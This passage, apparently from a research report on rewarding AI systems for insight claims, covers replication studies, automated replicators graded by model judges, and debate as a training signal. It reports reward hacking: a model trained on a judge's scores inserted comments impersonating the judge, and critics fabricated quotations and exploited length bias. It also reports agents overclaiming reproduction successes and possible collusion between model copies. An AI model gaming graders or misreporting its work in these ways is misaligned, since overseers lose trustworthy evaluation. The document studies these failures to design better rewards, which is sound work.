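The length of a claim also depends on the language it is written in. Finzi and colleagues cite the standard result that changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, however long the data. The constant hardly matters for a large dataset, but it could exceed the 91 bits at stake with claim 4. An author who could choose the language after seeing the data could therefore make almost any claim look short.

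Using a fixed language model to measure the text's length prevents this, but biases the score towards familiar ideas. The model might encode "Morning study keeps pupils on the course" in 60 bits but need 120 for claim 4. Claim 4 saves more bits per pupil, but it needs about 690 pupils to match the familiar claim's net saving. In a school with 600, the familiar claim, which is false, has a net saving of about 15 bits, while claim 4, which is true, has about 7. A human prior has the same bias, since people also find familiar ideas plausible. This is reasonable when data is scarce, but it means small datasets tend to favour conventional wisdom.

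The measure also weights every bit equally. Suppose a software fault prevents five pupils who use screen readers from opening the final exam. Predicting that they will drop out saves about 6.6 bits, fewer than it takes to encode even a short sentence. The school would still want to know about the fault more than almost anything else in its records. Conversely, a trivial claim, such as that every log-in record ends with the same time-zone code, could save thousands of bits if the scorer counted the whole record as data. A scorer therefore has to decide which outcomes the claim should explain, and rare but serious ones may need extra weight, as in Guo and colleagues' decision-based measure.

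### What the test costs

Counting the bits takes little compute when a model can supply the forecasts, and no human has to read anything. Scoring claim 4 on 1,000 pupils takes 1,000 predictions, plus one pass through a language model to count the bits in the sentence that states the claim. Prequential coding takes more compute if the forecaster is a neural network, because it has to update the network as the cases arrive. In practice a developer would update it after each batch.

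Finding the shortest explanation is much harder than scoring a given one. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any search may have missed a shorter explanation. Baek and colleagues tested NEO on a puzzle in which it had to explain how a series of multiplications turned one number into another, such as 73 into 273,750 in six steps. On chains longer than those in its training, its first guess worked on new numbers about 2% of the time. Drawing 1,024 candidate programs for each problem and choosing among them raised this to about 70%. Barber and colleagues usually limited themselves to six hypotheses per puzzle to save time and money.

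Cueva's complexity penalty has a different limitation, since calculating it requires the best fit to every dataset that could have occurred. Statisticians can calculate or approximate the penalty for a theory with a few parameters. But nobody can list everything that an explanation in ordinary English could have been stretched to fit, so the scorer has to use the explanation's length or judge its plausibility instead.

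Relying on human judgment means paying human raters again. At one minute per prediction and \$15 an hour, using one explanation to make a prediction for each of 1,000 pupils would cost \$250, and a search might consider thousands of explanations. Imitative generalization therefore depends on models that make the predictions in place of people.

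## Replication of the claim on new data

Claim 3 credits morning study with an effect that comes from parents' supervision, but it has scored well so far. It raised raters' accuracy by 10 points and saved about 125 bits per 1,000 pupils. Any test that only observes pupils who choose their own study times will favour it. The traditional scientific check is to repeat the study, but whether that reveals the error in claim 3 depends on which part people repeat.

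### Reproduction, replication and intervention

Reproduction means obtaining a reported result again from the original data, code or method description. For claim 3, a second analyst would open the school's log-in records and again find that 400 of the 500 early starters finished, compared with only 200 of the other 500. This would catch an arithmetic slip or a mislabelled column, but it can't show whether the pattern was a fluke of that year's pupils, because it uses the same pupils.

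Replication tests the same claim on new data, such as next year's cohort. If families behave as they did before, about 80% of the early starters and about 40% of the others will finish, and claim 3 will replicate.

In an intervention, researchers change the supposed cause and observe the result. Suppose the school assigns 1,000 new pupils at random, half to morning log-ins and half to later ones. Chance spreads the supervised pupils evenly between the groups, so about 300 of 500 finish in each, and the gap of 40 points disappears. The school can test claim 4 in the same way by offering a catch-up lesson to a random 150 of the 300 pupils who miss session two. About 30 of the other 150 will finish. If missing the session makes pupils drop out, far more than 30 of those offered the lesson should finish, perhaps as many as 116 if the lesson fully replaces the session.

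Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI systems testing their hypotheses on existing records can establish correlations but, without further assumptions, can't reliably predict what happens under new conditions. This limitation matters less when the original study was a randomised experiment, because replicating it repeats the intervention.

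Reproduction is still worth doing first, because there is no need to test a claim on new data if it fails. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a large test of reproducibility in its SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. The team tried to reproduce results from 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% of them and precisely for 54%. The precise rate was 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

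SCORE also measured robustness, which is whether a conclusion holds when the same data are analysed in other reasonable ways. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers, and 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion. 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

AI systems that do research have a similar disclosure problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 such systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

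### What one replication is worth

The value of a replication depends on how many claims were true to begin with. Suppose authors test 1,000 claims, of which 20% are true. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, here 80%, so 160 of the 200 true claims get a positive result. At the usual threshold, 5% of false claims would get one too. But authors can also choose which pupils to exclude, which outcome to use and when to stop collecting data. Seven independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of error, produce at least one false positive 30% of the time. At that rate, 240 of the 800 false claims also get through. Authors then report 400 findings, and 40% of them are true:

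$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.40$$

Now someone replicates all 400 with the analysis fixed in advance, so the error rate really is 5%, and again with 80% power.

| Stage | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by authors | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Reported as findings | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Passed one replication | 128 | 12 | 91% |
| Failed that replication | 32 | 228 | 12% |
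| Passed a second replication as well | 102 | 0.6 | 99% |

About 91% of the claims that pass one clean replication are therefore true, compared with 40% of the original claims. Most of the improvement comes from removing the author's freedom to choose the analysis. If the original studies had had a 5% false-positive rate, 80% of their findings would have been true before any replication.

The calculation also shows why replication protects against selective reporting. An author who searches the school's 100 irrelevant facts can report only the five or so that happen to fit, but each of those has only a 5% chance of passing again the following year.

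Using a language model changes the share of tested claims that are true, because it can produce thousands of claims with little effort and most may be false. If only 1% of the tested claims are true, about 2.6% of the reported findings are true. One successful replication raises that share to only 30%, and a second raises it to 87%. A system rewarded for every pass, with no penalty for failure, would also learn to produce as many claims as possible, since one false claim in 20 passes by luck. The developer can prevent this by penalizing failures. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure loses 0.1, a false claim loses 0.045 points on average and a true one gains 0.78.

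Penalties hurt some honest authors, though, because a replication with 80% power fails to confirm 32 of the 160 true findings.

### Half the papers in SCORE replicated

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate findings with new data. The replicators tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. All the claims were positive results, such as a difference between two groups. The replicators used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the data came in. Some teams recruited new participants, while others found existing data that the original studies had not used.

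In total, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and giving each paper equal weight lowers the rate to 49.3%. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10, where r is a correlation that runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measurements have in common, which is about 6% for the original median and 1% for the new one. Relationships that looked modest in the original papers were therefore mostly very weak in the new data.

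Some decline was inevitable, because the team replicated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to produce a positive result. Selective reporting probably accounts for much of the rest. Tyner and colleagues also examined all the results, positive or not, in 200 papers from the larger pool they had selected for SCORE, and estimated that 89.6% were significant. In the worked example above, only 40% of the claims would have been significant. Either these researchers were unusually good at choosing true hypotheses to test, or many of their negative results were never reported.

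The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of the original size, so chance can't explain most of the failures if the original effects were as large as reported. But power falls with effect size. A study of about 125 people has 80% power to detect r = 0.25 but only about 20% to detect r = 0.10. A replicator who trusts an inflated estimate may therefore recruit too few people and reject a real but weaker effect.

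Another 24 claims produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce only about seven such results, even if none of the 274 effects were real. Some of the effects presumably ran the other way among different people or at a later date, which makes it harder to treat every failed replication as proof of a false claim.

### The criterion has to come first

Tyner and colleagues also applied thirteen criteria for whether a replication had succeeded. The share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. Some of that spread arises because the criteria didn't all apply to the same papers, but most of it arises because they define success differently.

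For example, suppose researchers found r = 0.25 among 206 people in the original study and r = 0.10 among 545 people in the replication. These are the median values from SCORE.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Pass |
| The two studies pooled together are significant | Pass |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% interval (0.02 to 0.18) | Fail |
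| The replication's effect lies inside the original's 95% interval (0.12 to 0.37) | Fail |

If the author could choose the criterion after seeing the data, this claim would earn the reward, and so would many weaker ones. A hostile replicator with the same freedom could make the claim fail. The developer therefore has to choose and write down the criterion, sample size and analysis before anyone collects data.

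Pooling the original and replication data gave the highest success rate in SCORE, but it would be the worst choice for a reward because the author's own result counts towards the verdict. An original finding of r = 0.30 among 206 people would still be significant after pooling with a replication of 545 people that found a correlation of exactly zero. An author could therefore earn the reward by exaggerating the original result.

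The significance criterion avoids this but ignores the size of the effect. Suppose that next year 55% of the pupils who miss session two finish, and 65% of the rest, instead of the 20% and 77% in claim 4. With 300 and 700 pupils in the two groups, this difference is significant, so the claim passes even though it was badly wrong about how much the session matters. The logarithmic rule would catch the error, because the author's percentages would score about 160 bits worse over the 1,000 pupils than a forecast of 60% for everyone.

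A reward for getting the direction of an effect right can use the significance test, but rewarding a usable account of the effect requires the author to commit to numbers. Replacing the test with researchers' judgment would change little, since the verdicts of SCORE's own analysts had a correlation of 0.98 with the test's results.

### Can a forecast replace the replication?

Replications take months, so one shortcut is to predict their results and reward claims based on those predictions. SCORE was set up largely to find out whether people or machines could predict replication results.

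People predicted fairly well whether published claims would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two forecasting methods on 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, people traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim, and the organisers combined their estimates mathematically. On 37 replications, the markets were correct about 73% of the time and the groups 68%. With either method, a claim that replicated had a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that didn't. The New York Times (2026) gives a similar figure for the experts in SCORE, who were correct about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

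These forecasts are informative, but much less so than a replication. Suppose a forecaster is right about 73% of true findings and 73% of false ones. In the worked example, 40% of the 400 findings are true. Among the findings this forecaster approves, 64% would be true, compared with 91% of those that replicate.

The three AI systems described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) did worse. They were trained to predict experts' assessments of replicability, and they learned something about how those assessments were distributed, but they couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Part of the difficulty was the training target, since a system that imitated the experts perfectly would have repeated their mistakes.

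The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition to predict which claims would replicate, giving teams the results of past replications as training data. It scored them with the Brier rule, under which answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 and lower scores are better. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25. In the second, all fifteen did with their best models, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* puts the median accuracy at 63%, up from 51%. The Center said after that round that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction could be a viable way to handle the volume of new research. The third round used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25. The most confident forecasts were much too confident, but the Center notes that the forecasts still separated claims that replicated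 from those that didn't. Of the fifth of claims with the highest confidence scores, 61% replicated, against 29% of the fifth with the lowest.

That drop is a reason to be cautious about using forecasts as a reward. Moving from one collection of published studies to another worsened the calibration, even though nobody had written the health studies to get high forecasts. A system in training would be adjusting its claims to get them. It could learn to report large samples or choose cautious wording, whether or not its claims were any truer, and the reward would again measure a reader's reaction. Forecasts look more useful for deciding which claims to replicate, with the new data then used to judge those claims.

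### Automated replicators and the judge who grades them

Automating the replication can also reduce its cost. Most of the work so far concerns computing research, where an AI agent can run the whole experiment. Under the definitions used here, most of this work is reproduction, even when it is described as replication.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to run an experiment that recreates the figure. The agent has one hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor. Many of the original experiments were far larger, so the agent is told to run the most faithful smaller version.

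Grading is difficult because a smaller experiment won't produce the same numbers, and an agent could copy the figure perfectly without testing anything. Falck and colleagues call paper replication "inherently non-verifiable" and use a language model as the judge. Another model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. The judge gets the figure, the agent's code and a record of its work, and has ten minutes to inspect them and rerun the code. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and scientific integrity, and the reward is the average of these scores.

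Falck and colleagues used this reward to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding model. By the judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and 60% of unfamiliar tasks from other sciences. Some of the differences were in how the models conducted the research. One paper concerned an agent that learns skills in Minecraft and applies them to new tasks. Faraday had its agent learn the skills, while the best Claude attempt supplied a ready-made library of them, so its result did not test learning.

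The human evidence for the judge is weaker. Twenty researchers produced 117 rankings of the agents' attempts. The judge's rankings agreed with theirs at a Kendall's τ of 0.19, while the researchers agreed with one another at only 0.30. These figures probably understate how well the judge does on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which it disagreed with a simpler judge. The judge agreed with itself much more closely, at 0.66. This consistency makes training more stable, but the judge could still repeat the same errors. An agent that explains its shortcuts well might also mislead the judge, and adversarial critique has the same problem.

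A more basic obstacle to using these scores as an insight reward is that Replica rewards the replicator, and two of the reward's five parts depend on matching the paper's figure and supporting its claim. A replicator who did excellent work and showed that the claim was false would presumably lose marks on both. Rewarding the claim's author by the same score wouldn't work either. Every agent did worse on more recent papers, perhaps because the models had read less about them and the experiments needed more computing power. Authors with newer papers would therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to whether they were right. An author's reward needs a separate verdict on the claim, reached only after someone has established that the replicator did the work properly.

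#### A fixed number to reproduce

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, avoided some of this judgment by choosing a specific number and a tolerance before any agent started. Their benchmark contains 100 machine-learning papers from 2025. For one paper, the agent has to run its own experiment and obtain an accuracy of 79.42% on a particular set of images. A language model checks the logs to see where each reported number came from, and gives zero to an agent that copied its answer from the paper. The model agreed well with human graders on which attempts had succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1.

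The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when agents had to retrain the model and 15% when they had to write the code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents might do considerably better.

Agents' own reports of success were a poor substitute for the audit. Across 400 combinations of agent and paper, they claimed 128 successes, and the auditor confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed only 19 and had 27 confirmed.

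A failed replication is also weaker evidence against a finding when the replicator has a low success rate. In the worked example, a failure lowers the chance that the finding is true from 40% to 12% if the replicator has 80% power, but only to 29% if it can confirm just 41% of true findings. Salunkhe and colleagues had 76 runs in which the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Without human reproductions for comparison, they couldn't tell whether the agent was at fault or the difference came from random variation. They also couldn't rule out errors in the papers.

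#### Agents with new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to automating replication itself. It uses 39 studies from SCORE, 20 that met the human replicators' criteria and 19 that did not, to test agents based on four models, all now old. The agent based on GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 77% of the studies, and the other three agents did so on 49% to 67%. Guessing would get about half right.

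The 77% figure is for agents that were given the new data and the human team's code. Agreement fell when GPT-5 had to write the code. The agents were also bad at finding data. Among 19 studies whose new data were available online, GPT-5 found at least one of the necessary sources for 63% and all of them for only 16%. The remaining studies were experiments on people, which an agent can't rerun by searching the web. New data are usually the expensive part of testing an insight claim about the world, and these agents don't yet supply them.

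### True, replicable and still no insight

Claim 2, that pupils still active in week nine usually finish, will replicate every year. Replication doesn't account for what people already knew, so rewarding it alone would favour safe and obvious claims. A bonus for claims that forecasters doubted would help, but it would also encourage claims that are unlikely to be true.

Claim 1 fares worse, as it should, because it gives no guidance on how to measure a pupil's rhythm and readiness. A replicator would have to write down a measure before the course began. A developer can decline to reward a claim that nobody can turn into a test.

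Claim 3 also passes the replication test. Tyner and colleagues warn that a finding can replicate even when its interpretation is wrong, because the original study and the replication may share a confound or a faulty measure. The reward for a causal claim should therefore depend on the result of an intervention when one is possible.

A correct claim can also fail to replicate. Suppose the school begins to record session two, and pupils who miss it watch the video the same evening. Missing the live session no longer matters, so claim 4 fails in the new cohort, although it correctly explained the old one. Tyner and colleagues describe how this difficulty arises in practice. Someone replicating a 2009 study that used President Obama to examine political behaviour in the United States might use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about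 Obama or about presidents in general.

The author can reduce ambiguity by stating in advance where the claim should hold, for example "in courses where pupils can't catch up on session two". A narrow scope protects the author from unfair failures but also makes the claim less useful, so the reward should be smaller. The author must not add the condition after a failure, because any claim could then be saved by narrowing it to the cases in which it worked.

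### Bounties and collusion

Researchers often have little reason to do replications. According to The New York Times, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to replicate an AI paper and couldn't match its results. A journal rejected her report because it lacked novelty. The US National Institutes of Health plans to award grants for replicating key ideas, and a replication bounty would go further by paying whoever carries out an agreed test.

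Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a market in which AI systems put forward hypotheses and independent laboratories test them. A software contract would automatically pay a hypothesis's originator after a successful validation, and could also pay the laboratory its bounty. They acknowledge that the weak point is proving to the software that a physical experiment took place, since people may fabricate data to get paid. They suggest that instruments cryptographically sign measurements as they record them. A signature would show that a sensor produced a reading, but someone could still cheat by giving the sensor the wrong sample, so they add checks on materials and on tampering with sensors.

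Paying the bounty only for confirmations, or only for refutations, gives the replicator a reason to report that result. A flat fee removes this bias, but a replicator can collect it by doing no work and reporting that the claim failed to replicate, which will often be correct. The developer can catch this by including some claims already known to be true or false and withholding the fee from replicators who get them wrong.

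Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose an author earns \$10,000 if a claim passes, and the claim is false. An honest replication gives the author a 5% chance of passing, worth \$500, so the author could pay the replicator up to \$9,500 for a guaranteed pass. One remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose for falsified results in their market is a stake that the cheat forfeits if an audit finds the fraud. If auditors examine one replication in ten and always detect fraud, the stake must exceed \$95,000 for the replicator's expected loss to be larger than the largest bribe. Few small laboratories could afford that, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stakes favour rich institutions. Auditing half of the replications would reduce the necessary stake to \$19,000, but the additional audits would cost money.

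Assigning replicators at random and hiding the author's identity from them makes bribery harder, but this may not be enough with AI systems. If the author and the replicator are copies of the same model, they may share mistaken assumptions and make the same coding errors, so they can agree on a false result without communicating. Training them together would make this worse if both received more reward when claims passed. The developer should use replicators from a different source than the author and never let their reward rise with the author's.

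### Time and cost

A replication attempt in computing research is now cheap. The runs in *RECLAIM* cost \$12.21 each on average, mostly for graphics processors, or about \$66 for each confirmed reproduction. But training requires many attempts. Faraday's training used 80 attempts per step for at least 461 steps, or about 37,000 attempts of up to an hour each, and the judge graded each attempt three times. Human grading costs far more. Falck and colleagues paid £150 for each expert ranking, before bonuses.

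New data on people take much longer to collect. SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. Its teams started replications for 198 papers and completed them for 164. Small effects make replication harder still, because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect size. Achieving 80% power takes about 125 people for an effect of the published size (r = 0.25) and about 780 for one of the size SCORE found (r = 0.10).

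Waiting for outcomes can be a greater burden than recruiting participants. The online course takes ten weeks to produce an outcome, whether the school observes a new cohort or assigns log-in times. Testing a claim about a crop may take several growing seasons, and testing one about a chronic disease may take years. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model that made the claim. The result can still help train its successor or the forecasters who choose what to test next. But replication takes so much time and money that a developer could replicate only a sample of a system's claims.

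## Survival under adversarial critique

Arguing about a claim is much faster than replicating it, which can take years. Before the school moves any lessons to the morning, an opponent of claim 3 could point out that pupils log in early because their parents supervise them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 using this kind of opposition as a training signal. In their procedure, called debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who may know less than either of them, and the judge's decision sets their rewards.

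### How debate and consultancy work

The version that best suits an insight claim has an author and a critic:

1. The author states the claim and the reasons for it.
2. The critic reads this and argues against it.
3. In longer versions, the author replies.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the claim stands.

If the judge is a model, the scorer can sample several independent verdicts on the same exchange. The author's reward is the share $r$ of verdicts in the author's favour, and the critic's is $1-r$. With six favourable verdicts out of eight, the author gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards always sum to 1, the critic has an incentive to find faults and the author to leave none. A developer can train a single model to play both roles.

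In another version, two debaters defend rival answers to a question and the judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They often assign the adviser the wrong answer on half the questions, so a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer scores 50%. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where raters hear only the model's case.

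### Does survival count as an outcome?

A judge's verdict isn't an outcome check, because the author writes much of what the judge reads and can therefore influence the result. Survival is only indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often true claims survive than false ones. If a share $\pi$ of the claims is true to begin with, and true and false claims survive with probabilities $s_T$ and $s_F$, then

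$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{\pi s_T}{\pi s_T + (1-\pi)s_F}$$

In the worked example for replication, 40% of the reported findings were true. If 80% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones survive a debate, 73% of the survivors are true. If 80% of both survive, the share of true findings stays at 40%, so surviving the debate is no evidence that a finding is true.

Debate therefore relies on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. This is plausible because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while a critic needs to find only one inconsistency. But the online course shows how the premise could fail. A critic of claim 4 could say that pupils miss session two because they have already lost interest. That objection is false, but it has the same form as the true objection to claim 3 and sounds as sensible. A judge who has only the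 school's records can't tell which objection is right, because the records fit both claims and both objections.

The premise also has to hold as the debaters improve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states explicitly that better debaters should lead to better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This standard is stricter than average accuracy and suits a reward better, because training pushes the author towards whatever best persuades the judge.

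### What a critic adds when the judge is weak

The early support for debate came from experiments in which the debaters had read something the judge had not. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes one in which his team hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them certified quotations. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was better calibrated. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) repeated the comparison with language models as debaters. Michael reports that judges again did better with debate, and became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Human judges did better than model judges under every procedure.

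In these experiments, the debaters helped partly by fetching evidence. This is useful for insight claims too, since few judges will have read 1,000 pupils' log-in records. But the experiments leave open whether a critic helps a judge who already has the material.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested this by having a strong model write solutions to problems and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The judge saw the problem and the solution. In the debate condition, it also received arguments from a critic, which was free to agree with the solution. In consultancy, it received arguments only from the strong model defending its own answer. Neither condition required a model to argue against its own assessment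 of the solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by accepting everything.

| Task | Author and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
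| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

The +1.4 and −0.2 are indistinguishable from zero. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pair was 7.3 points, so the prompt's wording matters a good deal.

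Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique, treating the objection as testimony to summarise. With only five pairs, this explanation is no more than a reasonable hypothesis. In a later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say more simply that debate helps when the weak judge is above some threshold of capability.

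Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected barely changed. Reducing wrong acceptances matters more when the judgment is used as a reward, because accepting a bad explanation teaches the author to write more like it. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first written critique made no measurable difference.

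### Training the author against a critic

These judges were scoring models that had not been trained to beat them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when a model is trained on a judge's scores. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems by itself and was not itself trained during the experiment. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where those answers set the reward.

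| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. This was a gain of two percentage points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one.

With the judge alone, the author's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters more than the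 two points because a developer scoring insight claims would have no answer key to show when accuracy had started to fall.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one. The author learned to exploit this setup faster than the ordinary one, in which the judge sees a single solution. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the author worked no better than no critic.

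#### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured longer texts. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of any critic that exceeded them. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something like this prevents it. The limit is a drawback when judging insights, since a subtle statistical mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

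Even with limits, the trained critic was not reliably honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because it gained nothing by conceding. It pointed out steps that the author had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the author's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the author reply largely made up for the judge's handicap, though the author also began using bold type, capital letters and accusations.

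A parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 went worse in this respect. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the author's answers improved during training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, so the critic may have had few real mistakes to find. This is perhaps tolerable for mathematics, because the developer wants the author's answers and can discard the critiques. But if the verdicts decide which insight claims to reward, a critic that can get true claims rejected directly prevents them from being rewarded.

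Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on the premise that truth has the advantage. They froze the author and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It could recognise the truth, but this did little to help it persuade this judge, possibly because the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent.

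They also trained some models on only a fifth of the problems. The reward based on correct answers then generalised much worse to new problems, but the reward from the judge was less affected. They explain that each problem needs its own mathematics, while the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. An author who finds a phrase that persuades the judge can presumably use it for claims about schools, drugs and wars.

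#### A verdict on the answer only

The judge ruled only on whether the author's final answer was correct, so a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer was supposed to win. Kenton and colleagues note that this made the judge's job harder. Finding a flaw in the reasoning didn't show that the answer was wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

An insight claim is valuable for its reasoning, so judges in a debate about one have to decide whether its explanation holds. If a judge ruled only on claim 3's prediction that early starters finish more often, the claim would win even though the cause it gives is false. The mathematics experiment did not measure how well judges evaluate explanations. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect in subjects with no checkable answer.

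### What human judges take from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing what people learn. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The study had 507 human participants, about 100 in each of five conditions.

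Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). With consultancy, where a persuasive adviser has no opponent, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), but people became more confident, the same reaction an empty explanation produced.

But 57.6% is only a little better than tossing a coin. If a judge accepted 57.6% of true claims and rejected 57.6% of false ones, 48% of the survivors in the worked example would be true, up from 40%. One replication would raise the share to 91%. A developer could improve on this by using only confident verdicts. In this study, 61% of people who read a debate chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of the verdicts were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

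Carro and colleagues also asked some people about something other than the debated question. For example, a person might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They could work out the answer if they had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed, but not if they had learned only which debater was right about the 1970s. This is the closest the study comes to testing insight, and it closely resembles prediction gain.

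Accuracy on these related questions was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the later figure is not significantly different from chance (95% interval 49% to 67%; p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was nearly the same as on the debated questions. However, the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better, so the data are compatible with both substantial transfer and none. There is not yet firm evidence that people who read a debate gain an understanding they can use elsewhere.

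#### Model judges

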